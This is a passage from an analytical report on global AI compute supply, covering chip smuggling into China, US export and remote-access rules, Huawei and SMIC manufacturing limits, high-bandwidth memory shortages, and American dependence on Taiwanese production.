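Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or about 300,000 a year if most of the chips arrived in 2024 and 2025. Unofficial prices suggest demand has since outgrown supply. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices make smuggling more profitable, but they don't show how many chips reach China.

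Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad is even harder to measure, but Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute allows a rough calculation. China had about 1.05 to 1.2 million H100e of legal and domestic chips at the end of 2025, so smuggled and rented chips would have added almost as much. If 660,000 H100e of that was smuggled, Chinese companies were renting roughly 300,000 to 500,000 H100e.

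A new American rule could reduce Chinese companies' remote use of chips, which earlier controls on chip shipments did not cover. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have Chinese parent companies. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, or less than 1 percent of the compute at Huawei's Horinger site.

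The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among small sites. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. How much rented capacity Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences the department grants and how well operators identify their customers.

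### China's total additions in 2026

| Source | Estimated size | Period and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 880,000 H100e | production in 2026 |
| Other Chinese designers | about 400,000 H100e | 2026, assuming half an H100e per chip |
| Licensed H200s in mainland China | about 40,000 H100e | arrivals in 2026, by Grunewald's estimate |
| Smuggled chips | about 300,000 H100e | average yearly flow in 2024 and 2025 |
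| Capacity rented abroad | 300,000 to 500,000 H100e | total in use at the end of 2025 |

The first four sources add up to about 1.6 million H100e, or 5 to 6 percent of the world's additions in 2026. This would bring China's stock to about 3.3 million H100e but reduce its share of the world total from 8.6 to about 6.8 percent. The sum excludes the RTX PRO cards because they have no published H100e conversion. It also excludes rented capacity because those chips are in other countries and the figure for them is the total rented rather than the amount added in the year.

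Even if all 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong entered the mainland by the end of the year, China's share would fall to about 8 percent. Chinese-designed chips account for almost four fifths of the additions in this estimate, so Huawei's production matters more to China's total than any other source.

### The dispute over selling H200s

McGuire opposes H200 sales because they could give China far more compute than its own factories can. He calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would provide more compute than China could manufacture in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Even his high estimate for Chinese production in 2027, 4 million Ascend 950s, equals only about 2 million H100e. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, 3 million H200s would give each company 750,000. A data centre containing one company's whole share would be nearly three times as powerful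 as the largest one operating when McGuire wrote.

Based on the figures above, another 3 million H200s would raise China's share of the world's compute to about 13 percent at the end of 2026. McGuire also argues that Huawei's chips are poor substitutes for Nvidia's in training. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as the H100, and Huawei does not plan a chip that beats the H200 until the end of 2027.

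The calculation is correct, but selling 3 million H200s in China was never realistic under the January policy, because Nvidia would have had to ship 6 million to American customers. It made about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, only a fifth of them from the Hopper generation, and about half that total in 2024. If every Hopper chip from those two years had been an H200 for an American customer, the limit would have been about 1.6 million. McGuire was writing before the Commerce Department set this limit, but his concern does not depend on the higher figure, since even 1.6 million would have nearly doubled China's stock.

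Nvidia argues that selling chips in China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers who build on Nvidia chips write code for Nvidia's software, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei gets the revenue and the developers, which both help it improve. In April 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He resigned in November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

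Beijing seems to take the risk of dependence seriously, since it has restricted H200 imports even though Chinese companies badly need computing power. McGuire thought its earlier block on the H20 was "almost certainly" a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips. That explanation looks weaker now that Beijing has also restricted the H200, which is a better chip, though Beijing could still be holding out for Blackwell.

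For now, most H200s sold to China would add to its computing capacity rather than replace Huawei chips, because memory shortages limit Huawei's production and demand exceeds what Chinese designers can supply. This weakens Nvidia's argument for the sales, which works best if each H200 replaces a Huawei chip. Beijing can also let companies buy H200s for training while reserving inference for domestic chips. China would then get the computing power it lacks without giving up much of the market that supports Huawei. Sales could still slow the spread of Huawei's software among developers who train models, but any benefit from continued dependence on Nvidia would come years after China gained the extra compute.

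### Capital spending

American companies are also spending far more on new capacity. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total of about $740 billion covers buildings and other equipment as well as AI chips.

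*AI data centers* reports Epoch AI's June 2026 projection that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Much of this money goes to renting capacity that cloud companies have built, so adding it to their capital spending would count some chips twice.

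Comparable 2026 plans for the big Chinese companies are harder to find. McGuire cites Goldman Sachs figures from late 2025 in which American cloud companies invested seven times as much as their Chinese competitors, rising to nine times by 2027. Dividing $740 billion by those ratios gives roughly $80 billion to $105 billion for China. The $740 billion and the Goldman Sachs ratios may cover different companies, so this is only a rough estimate.

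McGuire attributes the low Chinese figure mainly to a lack of chips to buy, and the RTX PRO orders support this explanation. The orders totaled $70 billion, close to the whole implied annual budget, and Nvidia could deliver almost none of them. Some of the orders may be inflated, because buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need.

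## China's ability to manufacture advanced AI chips

Chinese companies can do every step of making an AI chip, but with older equipment and in much smaller quantities than Nvidia's suppliers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production most in 2026. Huawei is using up a stockpile of foreign memory faster than Chinese factories can replace it. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 memory will be less scarce and the weaker performance of each Huawei chip will matter more.

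Most of the evidence concerns Huawei because it is the largest Chinese designer. It shipped 812,000 of the roughly 1.65 million AI chips that Chinese companies supplied in 2025, according to IDC figures in 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026).

### Printing logic dies without EUV

The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how closely it can print parallel lines in one exposure:

**Finest spacing ≈ wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)**

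The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best deep-ultraviolet machines use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so in theory the closest lines they can print in one exposure are about 71 nanometres apart. A standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and has a numerical aperture of 0.33, which lowers the limit to about 20 nanometres. The closest wires on a 7-nanometre-class chip are roughly 40 nanometres apart (node names stopped matching real dimensions long ago). Of the two types of machine, only EUV can print them in one exposure.

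SMIC, China's leading foundry, works around the resolution limits of its lithography machines by splitting a chip's pattern across two exposures. The first prints every second line, and the second, shifted slightly, prints the lines in between. Engineers can also coat the sides of a printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two finer lines in its place.

Both methods are slow. A layer with two exposures takes twice as long on the lithography machine, and every pass adds coating, etching and cleaning. The second pattern must also align with the first to within a few nanometres. Small losses at each step add up. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1 percent of the dies, about a quarter of them would be lost.

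SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for TSMC's N3P. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 showed that SMIC had improved its density but still had a significant efficiency gap. SMIC's next process should be about 20 percent denser. TSMC is also improving, and Epoch AI expects its best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

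Yield is harder to estimate. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. That figure is more than a year old, and yield varies with the design. But Huawei's move to smaller dies, which are less likely to contain a defect, suggests that yield is still a problem. Its Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400.

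The table shows why a foundry whose wafers have many defects would prefer the smaller design. It assumes that half of the 400-square-millimetre dies work and that the larger dies have the same defect density.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that fit on a wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Yield | 32% | 50% |
| Working dies per wafer | 25 | 72 |
| Finished chips per wafer | 13 | 36 |
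| Compute per wafer | 10 H100e | 18 H100e |

Each Ascend 950 is weaker than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides almost twice as much compute.

The 950 is also a bigger test of SMIC than the 910C was. Epoch AI says Huawei got around export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than 2 million logic dies this way. Two million dies would be enough for up to a million 910Cs, nearly all of the roughly 1.04 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to have made by the end of 2026. The number of 910Cs produced is therefore weak evidence of SMIC's ability to manufacture in volume.

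At a 50 percent yield, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 would need about 30,000 wafers, or 2,500 a month. SMIC doesn't publish its capacity at this node. Huawei's phone chips need some of that capacity, and Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that 15 Chinese chip designers are competing for a share. Liang and Li consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design.

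SMIC's accounts don't show how tight its capacity for advanced chips is. The company used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. That rate covers all its factories, including those that make much older kinds of chip. According to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, but the AI-related products SMIC singled out were power-management, speciality memory and controller chips, none of which are AI accelerators.

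### Equipment controls and China's own EUV machine

ASML has never shipped an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government would not license the export. The Netherlands also requires licences for ASML's more capable deep-ultraviolet machines. Epoch AI expects these limits to keep SMIC at processes equivalent to 5 nanometres or larger until at least the end of the decade. SMIC could reach smaller processes by using more exposures per layer, but its output would fall and its costs would rise.

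China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI estimates that China won't have useful EUV machines until after 2030.

A prototype needs much more development before it becomes a production machine, which has to print hundreds of wafers a day with almost perfect alignment. ASML delivered its first demonstration EUV machines in 2006, and the first phones with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019. China's engineers may need less time because they know the approach works and can copy parts of it. Even so, a prototype from 2025 is unlikely to add much to China's chip output this decade.

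Export controls are much looser on the tools that join finished dies. Chinese companies can still buy most of the machines for hybrid bonding, a technique that connects two dies directly through tiny copper pads. The main exceptions are tools that etch vertical channels through the silicon and fill them with metal. The rules cover etching tools from the American company Lam Research but not those from Japan's Tokyo Electron.

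Chinese buyers seem to be using this opening. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

### Why memory limits output in 2026

The US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had prepared by buying about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million, and that a fifth of the memory is wasted in packaging. An Ascend 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight, so under these assumptions the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made from the stockpile used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000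 910Cs.

The next table divides Huawei's expected 2026 chip production by the source of the chips' memory. The chip quantities are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the last column multiplies them by each chip's rating in H100e.

| Memory source | Chip | Number | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 H100e |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 H100e |
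| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 H100e |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 H100e |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **870,000 H100e** |

Rounding explains the small difference from Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. Chinese HBM supports only about 14 percent of the compute. The smuggling figures are the weakest. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory and calls them highly speculative.

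Huawei designed the 950PR to avoid the HBM shortage. The chip has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, 1.6 terabytes per second. It suits prefill, the stage of inference when a model processes the user's prompt, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. Generating the answer takes more bandwidth, so Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT.

HBM doesn't limit production of Huawei's 950PR, so in theory the company could build far more than the 750,000 it plans. Something else seems to be limiting production, possibly SMIC's capacity, the worldwide shortage of ordinary memory, or low demand for chips that are slow at generating text.

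China depends mostly on CXMT, its largest memory maker, to replace its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An HBM stack has thin memory dies on top of a base die that routes signals in and out. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* finds that CXMT faces separate bottlenecks in the memory dies, the base die and the packaging that binds the stack together.

Small error rates compound in stacking because every layer must be added correctly for the stack to work. If each of eight layers has a 95 percent chance of going on correctly, 66 percent of finished stacks will work. At 85 percent per layer, only 27 percent will.

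CXMT's actual yield is near the lower of those results. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes CXMT's first small batches of HBM3E, the memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In late October, two people told Reuters that CXMT would start production even though as few as 20 percent of the chips were usable (*China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, gives a range of 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. CXMT therefore needs roughly two and a half to three and a half times as many wafers as SK hynix to make the same amount of working memory.

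No Chinese company was making HBM in volume by 25 November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with HBM under its own brand but hasn't said who makes the memory. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 therefore looks high. Without those chips, Huawei's output would drop to about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3 percent of Nvidia's.

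CXMT has money to expand. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times as much as a year earlier. But CXMT also has a reason to expand HBM production slowly, because ordinary memory sells at high prices and far less of each wafer is wasted. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start production of about 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. The 2028 figure would still be only a fifth of its memory production.

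Chinese companies are stronger in packaging, the last step. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. But HBM needs newer skills. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warns that assembly could limit supply even if CXMT makes good memory dies. JCET has shown a package design for HBM3E but lacks the capacity to manufacture it, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.

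### Breaking down the gap with Nvidia

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, without the stockpile, smuggling or lower-bandwidth memory. It divides the gap with Nvidia into two parts:

**Output gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM**

"Usable" memory is memory that ends up in a working chip, so the first part covers both wafer supply and production losses. Epoch AI repeats the calculation using memory bandwidth instead of compute.

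| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Total compute** | **about 200 times** | **about 100 times** |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total bandwidth** | **71 times** | **32 times** |

Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000 H100e, or 3.8 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Only 120,000 of those H100e use Chinese HBM, which is 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output and accounts for the 200-fold gap. The lower figure shows what would be left if Huawei lost its other sources of memory, so it is a poor guide to Huawei's actual sales this year.

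The 2026 gap is so large partly because CXMT's expansion has only just begun. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's wafer figures for CXMT as year-end production rates, then allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output by three quarters. Both seem reasonable, and the delay in CXMT's production so far supports them.

By 2028 Huawei could make the equivalent of almost 1 million Nvidia H100s (H100e) a year using Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. The gap in memory between the two companies is shrinking, but Nvidia gets much more compute from each gigabyte. Some of that advantage comes from Huawei's own designs. Its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will have 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Epoch AI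 thinks most of this year's 950DTs have 96 gigabytes. The 960DT should offer twice the compute of those chips with three times the memory, so it would have a third less compute per gigabyte.

If Huawei put only 192 gigabytes of memory in each 960DT, the same memory supply would be enough for 50 percent more chips. Huawei's 2028 output would rise to about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, still under 2 percent of Nvidia's. SMIC would have to produce 50 percent more logic dies, and Epoch AI notes that using less memory per chip could make logic dies the bottleneck instead of memory.

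Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) wouldn't let Huawei match Nvidia's output. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can generate text. With Chinese HBM, Huawei would ship 1.4 percent of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. The 2028 gap for inference could therefore be about a third as large as the compute figures suggest, but Nvidia would still ship about 30 times as much bandwidth.

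### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That is 18 times the HBM capacity Epoch expects China to have at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips a year, or 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's likely output in 2028. Some analysts expect China to reach 1.4 million memory wafers a month, which would lower Huawei's annual output to the equivalent of about 8 to 13 million H100s.

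In this scenario, China's HBM capacity grows about fivefold from 2028 to 2030, which explains only part of this jump from under 1 million H100e in 2028. The rest comes from an assumption that Huawei's 2030 chip will do three times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as the Ascend 960.

The scenario would also require far more logic production. If Huawei's designs used silicon as efficiently as the Ascend 950 does, with a 20 percent gain in density and half the dies working, 12 to 18 million H100e would require roughly 45,000 to 70,000 SMIC wafers a month. This year's Ascend 950s need about 2,500 a month. Better circuit designs could reduce the number of wafers required, but SMIC would still have to expand enormously at its most difficult node. Epoch AI treats its projections through 2028 as upper limits because logic or packaging could run short first, and the same caution applies to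 this scenario.

### Huawei's faster roadmap

Huawei updated the release schedule for its Ascend AI chips at its annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. 董 (2026) reports in *华为全联接大会* that the Ascend 960DT will now come out in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter. Huawei says both will double the performance of the current generation. The 970 will follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

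The new date for Huawei's Ascend 960DT suggests that Nvidia's lead in 2027 may be smaller than Epoch AI expects. It forecasts that the lead in peak performance per chip will grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times that year. That matches a comparison of Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 petaflops in a 4-bit format, with Huawei's Ascend 950, at 2 petaflops. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second.) The 960DT should reach about 4 petaflops, which would limit Nvidia's lead to about 9 times if the chip ships in volume early in 2027. Huawei would still be years behind, since its first chip likely to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, is the Ascend 970 in late 2028.

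An earlier launch also doesn't increase the memory supply. The 960DT's memory will deliver 9.6 terabytes per second, which would take about eight stacks of HBM3E, the product CXMT is struggling to make. Huawei admitted at the conference that supply can't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

SMIC's next process offers only a small gain in transistor density, so most of the improvement in Huawei's chips through 2028 has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Huawei's packaging partners will therefore become more important, because each failed package will waste more scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

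### Linking more chips together

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks with 6,912 optical modules. In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Liao argues that analysts should judge Huawei by systems like this one, not by single chips. His comparison with Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack shows the benefit and drawback of this approach.

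| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit compute | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| HBM | 49.2 terabytes | 13.8 terabytes | 3.6 |
| Power | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts | 3.9 |

The research firm Forrester rates Huawei's CloudMatrix design highly for inference and thinks its extra power use may be acceptable in China, where electricity is cheap and plentiful. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a bigger problem, because it is Huawei's scarcest component and CloudMatrix uses about twice as much of it per unit of compute as Nvidia's rack.

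The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, should connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. Huawei planned to release the full-size version in the fourth quarter of 2026, but the machine it showed in July had 1,024 chips. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects this year would be enough for only 39 full-size systems.

董 reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 supernodes (its general name for these linked systems) built with Ascend 950 chips. With 1,024 chips each, they would contain over a million chips, about as many Ascend 950s as Huawei is likely to make all year. 腾讯科技's account of the same speech is more plausible because it gives 1,000 as the total for Ascend supernodes of all kinds, many of which may be older or smaller.

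Connecting thousands of chips also leaves less bandwidth between some of them. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips, so it groups them into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and data moving between pods shares fewer connections. The design works well if software keeps most traffic local. Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth figures needed to judge how well it works otherwise.

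Huawei is also improving the connections between its chips. The Ascend 960 supernode, due in the second half of 2027, places its optical components beside the chips. Li (2026), in *Huawei Connect 2026*, reports that Huawei designed the supernode for models with up to 10 trillion parameters. Huawei says 5,500 of these optical components replace 48,000 conventional modules and reduce power use by more than 550 kilowatts.

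Better networking can only reduce the time that chips spend waiting. If Huawei's chips use about 30 percent of their rated performance in large training runs, perfect networking and software would let them do a little over three times as much work. Nvidia's total output this year is about 26 times Huawei's, before allowing for the performance that Nvidia's own systems lose.

### Stacking logic

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of 5- to 7-nanometre-class logic hold up to twice as many transistors as one layer in the same footprint, and some signals travel a shorter distance because they go vertically between the layers instead of across a die. Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, though the stacked chip would still use more power and cost more than one made on a true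 1.4-nanometre process.

Huawei is starting with phone processors. It says its 2026 Kirin chip has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41 percent less power and runs 13 percent faster than the previous model. The power and speed gains don't occur together, because Huawei measured the power saving at a lower speed and voltage.

Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies will. If untested dies were bonded in pairs, about 50 percent of the phone pairs would work, but only 1 percent of the large ones. For pairs of 400-square-millimetre dies, the size used in the Ascend 950, the figure would be about 12 percent. Testing each die first and bonding only good ones avoids much of this loss, but requires placing dies one at a time. Heat is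 also a problem, since an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and a phone chip about ten.

Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship Feynman, its first generation with stacked logic, in 2028. If both of Feynman's layers use TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, as Epoch AI assumes, it will have nearly four times the transistor density of Huawei's 2028 Ascend chip. Stacking could help Huawei keep improving its chips without EUV, but it won't give Huawei an advantage over Nvidia.

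### The case for faster progress

Cunningham (2026) makes the most detailed argument for optimism about Chinese chips in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. He estimates that Nvidia's GB300 generates text only about three times as fast as an Ascend 950DT, and that the two use about the same energy per word. He puts Nvidia's advantage in training at eight to ten times. He concludes that China is close to "practical self-sufficiency", although it needs more chips, power and engineering to do the same work.

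If he is right about inference, H100e overstates Nvidia's lead in the part of the market Huawei cares about most. But his figures come from a model of how the chips should perform, and the 950DT was not yet on sale when he wrote. They also compare individual chips, so they don't account for how few 950DTs Huawei can make.

Optimists can also point to Chinese companies' progress under export controls. Huawei has brought a major chip forward by nine months. CXMT made its first HBM3E less than two years after the United States cut off foreign supplies, and it started mass production of a new generation of ordinary memory in September, according to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*. Yields are normally low when a factory starts making a new product, and they usually improve with practice. Chinese designers will buy almost anything CXMT can make, so it can keep producing while it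 improves. Industry observers quoted in Chinese state media expect much bigger breakthroughs within three years, as designers, toolmakers and packaging companies improve together.

China could become a very large producer of AI compute and still be far behind Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 would be between half and three quarters of what Nvidia will make in 2026. That single year's output would also be about four to five times all the compute China is likely to have at the end of 2026.

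CXMT's yield will be an early test of this case. Raising it from 25 percent to SK hynix's 70 percent would nearly triple the memory CXMT gets from each wafer, without new factories or lithography machines. Epoch AI already assumes some improvement by 2028, so Huawei would beat the forecast only if CXMT gets there sooner and SMIC can supply enough logic dies to go with the memory.

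## The United States' dependence on chips made abroad

The American lead in compute depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC now makes some of Nvidia's logic dies in Arizona, but it has no plant in the United States that can package them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Every Nvidia AI chip therefore passes through Taiwan before it reaches an American data centre, and this is unlikely to change before 2028.

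### Where an Nvidia server comes from

TSMC makes the GPU wafers for current Nvidia servers either in Taiwan or at its plant near Phoenix. The Phoenix wafers then travel about 7,000 miles to Taiwan because all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines are there (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*). TSMC packages the dies with HBM from SK hynix and Samsung plants in South Korea or from Micron's plants in Taiwan and Japan. Contract manufacturers assemble the servers in Taiwan, Mexico and other countries. Foxconn and Wistron are setting up plants in Texas to do more of this assembly, but the GPUs they install will still come from Taiwan.

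TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chain chokepoints, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about the same level. The table also shows revenue shares for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second quarter of 2026 and, from Federal Reserve data, Taiwan's share of American server imports.

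| Step | Main locations | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Taiwan, some in Arizona | TSMC: about 90% of the most advanced chips |
| HBM | South Korea | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | TSMC: about 90% |
| Servers, boards and parts | Taiwan, Mexico, Vietnam | Taiwan: 53% of US imports in July 2025 |

Estimates of Taiwan's share of logic chip production vary with what they include. *Artificial Intelligence* puts it at 92 percent, using a source from 2021. Bloomberg Economics puts it at 62 percent, based on factory capacity in 2024. Its figure is lower, probably because it includes advanced plants that Intel and Samsung run outside Taiwan. The 92 percent figure is a better guide for AI chips, since the big American designers rely on TSMC.

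Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about two thirds of the component cost of American AI chips by the end of 2025. Even if TSMC moved all its logic production to Arizona, most of a chip's components, measured by cost, would still come from abroad.

### Imports of AI hardware

US customs records track imports but have no code for AI chips. The code for GPUs shows far fewer imports than Nvidia's production would suggest, probably because most GPUs cross the border inside boards and servers. The World Trade Organization's broader definition of AI-related goods covers about 100 product lines, many of which have little to do with AI.

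de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, use a narrower definition. They add up three customs codes, which cover servers, other computer units such as the boards that hold Nvidia's GPUs, and parts such as graphics cards. Combining the codes also reduces the effect of countries classifying the same goods differently. In July 2025, the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under the server code, while Taiwan recorded only $3.9 billion of exports. For all three codes together, the two countries' totals were close, at $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion.

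World trade in these goods reached $272 billion in the first half of 2025, up 65 percent from a year earlier. The Federal Reserve's monthly tables show American imports rising from $13.2 billion in July 2024 to $24.3 billion in July 2025, about half the world total. Taiwan directly supplied 53 percent of those imports, compared with 28 percent in the first quarter of 2023. Taiwan's exports of these goods to the United States equaled about 14 percent of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025.

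Taiwan's real share is higher because Mexico assembles hardware for the American market with many parts from Taiwan, so a server counted as a Mexican import may contain Taiwanese chips. The three codes also include ordinary servers and computer parts, and they exclude some AI products that customs officers file under other codes. The data end in July 2025, so they leave out more than a year of rapid growth.

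Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, uses a broader definition and covers all of 2025. AI-related goods made up 23 percent of American imports that year, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). About half were compute hardware, and the rest included electrical, networking and cooling equipment. Waugh calculates that the American goods trade deficit would have been about $200 billion smaller without the AI boom.

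### What American plants make now

TSMC's first Arizona fab, or fabrication plant, has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. TSMC doesn't publish the fab's output. Its 2020 plan was for 20,000 wafers a month, and it now says only that the whole campus will produce "tens of thousands". By comparison, TrendForce reports that TSMC expects to be able to make about 180,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometre process alone by the end of 2026.

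TSMC's Arizona fab could become less useful for AI until it runs a 3-nanometre process in volume, which won't happen until the second half of 2027. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, uses that process. Until then, as Nvidia replaces Blackwell with Rubin, a growing share of its logic chips will have to come from Taiwan.

Intel also makes leading-edge chips in Arizona. It says its Fab 52 can start more than 10,000 wafers a week, or about 43,000 a month, on its 18A process. But Intel uses 18A mainly for its own laptop and server processors, and doesn't expect normal yields until early 2027. It is also the only company doing advanced packaging on a large scale in the United States, which it does at a plant in New Mexico.

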